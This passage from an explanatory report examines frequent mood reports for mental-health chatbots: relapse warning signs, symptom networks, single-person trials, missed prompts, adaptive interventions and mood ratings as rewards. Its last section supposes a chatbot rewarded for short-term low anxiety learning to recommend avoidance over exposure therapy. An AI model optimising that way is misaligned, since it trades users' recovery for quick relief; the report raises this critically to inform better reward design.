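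With these settings, a person whose condition is stable should have a false alarm about once every 370 reports, so a company with 100,000 such users reporting daily would get about 270 false alarms a day. This rate depends on a well-measured baseline, and Schreuder and colleagues gave each simulated person 300 baseline reports. If a baseline has only 14 daily reports, with a correlation of 0.4 between consecutive days, its typical error is 0.41 standard deviations, which is most of the distance between the baseline and the alarm limit. With errors that large, some users would get repeated false alarms and others would get no alarm when they needed one.

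Everyday circumstances, such as bad events and weekends, also affect the ratings. In the simulations, when these effects were strong, adjusting for them made true alarms come up to 16 reports earlier. But when the records of bad events contained errors, false alarms came sooner. A chatbot that inferred bad events from conversation would therefore need to identify them accurately.

The best evidence from patients comes from *Recurrence of depression can be foreseen by monitoring mental states* (2023), which followed 41 people who had recovered from depression and were coming off antidepressants. They completed five reports a day for four months, and 22 relapsed.

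| Warning sign | Appeared before a relapse | Appeared in people who stayed well |
|---|---|---|
| More worry and negative thoughts about oneself | 18 of 22 (82%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| More stress, irritation and restlessness | 10 of 22 (45%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |

For most participants, the changes appeared at least a month before the relapse, early enough for a clinician to act. But more than half of this group relapsed, which makes an alarm more likely to be right than it would be where relapse is rarer. If only 100 of 1,000 people were going to relapse, the sign based on worry and negative thoughts would flag 82 of them and about 379 others, so 18% of its alarms would be correct. For the stress sign, the figure would be about 32%. These estimates are uncertain, because 2 false alarms among 19 people are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 33%. The results also didn't hold up with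 fewer reports per day, so they may not apply to an app that asks only once a day.

Swings in mood can warn of a relapse when average mood doesn't. *Monitoring emotional intensity and variability to forecast depression recurrence in real time* (2024), apparently a study of the same 41 people, found that variability increased before 23% to 36% of relapses, depending on the emotion or type of thinking. False alarms occurred in 0% to 16% of those who stayed well. These warnings overlapped little with those based on averages, so it makes sense to monitor both.

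A more ambitious theory is that people recover more slowly from small upsets as a relapse approaches, so each report becomes more like the one before and moods vary more widely. *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal* tested this in 37 people who completed an average of 524 reports each. The predicted signals preceded relapse in only 32.9% of participants. An alarm from any of these methods is a good reason to phone the patient, but none of them is reliable enough to justify cancelling an appointment when there is no alarm.

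### Symptom networks and single-person trials

Some researchers use momentary reports to draw a network of one person's symptoms. Each symptom is a point, and a line joins two symptoms that tend to change together or one after the other. *Using person-specific networks in psychotherapy* (von Klipstein, Riese and colleagues, 2020) suggests that these networks could help patients and therapists develop a shared explanation of the patient's problems. If poor self-image usually comes before sadness, for example, they might work on self-image. The order alone doesn't prove that poor self-image causes the sadness, since an argument with a partner could damage self-image in the morning and mood by the evening.

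Estimating these networks also takes far more data than most patients will provide. If each of 10 symptoms could affect itself and the other nine at the next report, there are 100 possible links to estimate, and two weeks of daily reports provide only 13 pairs of consecutive days to estimate them from. *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice* cites research in which such time-based measures added little information beyond a person's average and variability, and were mostly too unreliable to use.

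Specialists also showed very little agreement on how to analyse even one person's data, according to *The long road from person-specific models to personalized mental health treatment*. At one clinic, fewer than half of the student therapists thought their clients' networks would inform treatment, even though they had attended repeated presentations on these models. *Adding Meaning and Context to Nodes and Edges* notes that there are still no guidelines to ensure that the networks are useful in guiding care. Until that changes, a chatbot should show people a graph of their mood with notes on what happened each day instead of a network.

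Single-person trials are better at showing cause and effect. A person uses a breathing exercise in some fortnights, chosen at random, and compares the reports from those fortnights with the rest. With one fortnight on the exercise, one off it, and the equivalent of six independent reports in each, the exercise would have to improve mood by about 1.1 standard deviations to be distinguishable from chance. Four fortnights of each would halve the required improvement, but the trial would take 16 weeks.

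Alternating between treatments also works only if their effects wear off quickly, and people can't unlearn a way of handling worry for two weeks. Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises* by giving each person a baseline period of random length before treatment. If people's reports improve when their own treatment begins, whatever the date, the treatment is a more likely explanation than the end of exams or a change in the weather.

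### Missed prompts and repeated asking

Participants in Elmer and colleagues' study completed 85% of their surveys, but they were paid 160 to 250 Swiss francs depending on how many they answered. Companies can't expect the same completion rate from unpaid users. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* combined 23 studies and found an average completion rate of 79%. The rate in a new study would likely fall between 49% and 93%.

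Missing reports can bias an average just as missing questionnaires can. If Person F had ignored the phone on four of the days rated 1, the average of the other ten days would be 5.2, compared with 4.0 for all fourteen. The average can also be too low, since people may ignore prompts when they are enjoying themselves with friends.

Asking people the same questions repeatedly can also change their answers. In *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, restlessness fell over time in more than half of the people who stayed well. One possible reason is initial elevation bias, a tendency to report more negative feelings at the start of a study than later. If a company introduced its chatbot and mood prompts on the same day, this bias would look like an early benefit. It could also make the baseline too high, which would hide worsening symptoms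 later. Starting the prompts a couple of weeks before the chatbot would reduce both problems.

### Support that adapts to the reports

A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses momentary reports or phone data to decide when to offer help. Elmer and colleagues studied one that sent messages encouraging people to contact someone they knew. At each prompt, the app randomly applied one of four rules: send the message if distress was above a fixed cut-off, send it if distress was above the person's own threshold, send it if the person said that talking to someone would help, or don't send it.

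Participants sought support after about a third of the messages. They rated the messages as better timed and more helpful when they had said that talking would help than when the app had relied on their distress ratings. This is partly circular, because someone who has just said that talking would help will probably welcome a suggestion to do so. Still, it is a reason to try asking people directly before building a complicated model of when they need help. The messages reduced distress by only 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations, in an exploratory analysis of a very small sample.

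*Proximal Effects of a Transdiagnostic, Ecological Momentary Intervention for Enhancing Resilience* (Gugel, Rauschenberg and colleagues, 2026) examined exercises that an app offered to young people when their stress or negative mood was high. Among 37 participants, negative mood at the next report was 0.12 standard deviations lower when they had completed an exercise than when they hadn't, but the uncertainty range included zero. Participants also chose whether to do the exercise, and they may have been more willing when they were already starting to feel better.

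The app offered the exercises at the worst moments, so without a comparison, regression to the mean would probably have made them look very effective. If someone's distress is two standard deviations above their usual level and consecutive reports correlate at 0.4, their next report should be only 0.8 standard deviations above that level, even without an exercise.

Language models have not yet clearly improved this kind of system. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) evaluated a system that chose which questions to ask next and when to ask them. Adding the language model did not improve the measured results, but one expert involved in the study preferred the complete system in most comparisons where they had a preference. The explanations the model wrote for its choices may have made ordinary choices look better.

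### Mood reports as a reward

Six reports a day for eight weeks would give a chatbot up to 336 ratings per user, compared with a single change in PHQ-9 score. A developer could find out much sooner which replies were followed by a better mood. But what the system learns depends on which ratings the developer counts and when.

*Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (2025) tested a reinforcement-learning system with 70 students over two weeks. The reward measured the students' receptivity to interventions, so the system could learn when they were willing to take part but not whether taking part helped them.

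Rewarding a better mood at the next report would be closer to the real goal, but like a reward for feeling better at the end of a session, it would favour quick relief over exposure therapy, in which people face what they fear. According to the usual explanation, summarised by Fisher and colleagues, avoidance briefly reduces fear, so people keep doing it and their symptoms persist. This invented example shows the average weekly anxiety, from 0 to 10, of someone afraid of buses.

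| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps avoiding buses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes a bus most days | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A chatbot rewarded for low anxiety over the first two weeks would learn to recommend avoidance. Average anxiety is equal for avoidance and exposure at the end of week 5, and lower for exposure only from week 6. Collecting more ratings in the first two weeks would only add evidence for the wrong recommendation.

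Anxiety ratings also can't show what a person has given up to stay calm, so the prompts should ask what people did as well as how they felt. *Just in Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavioral Activation in Patients with Depression* (Chakhssi, Nuij and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for testing prompts meant to help depressed patients carry out activities between therapy sessions. The study has no published results yet, but this is a more promising use of frequent contact than trying to improve every mood rating.

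A developer could instead base the reward on reports from a fixed later period, such as weeks 7 and 8, and use earlier reports only to check for warning signs. This gives up much of the speed that made momentary reports attractive, but it doesn't penalize the chatbot for a difficult first fortnight. The early checks matter because discomfort isn't always a sign that treatment is working. More fear on the first few bus rides is expected, but growing hopelessness is not, and it should prompt a call from a clinician even if the treatment plan allows for difficult first weeks.
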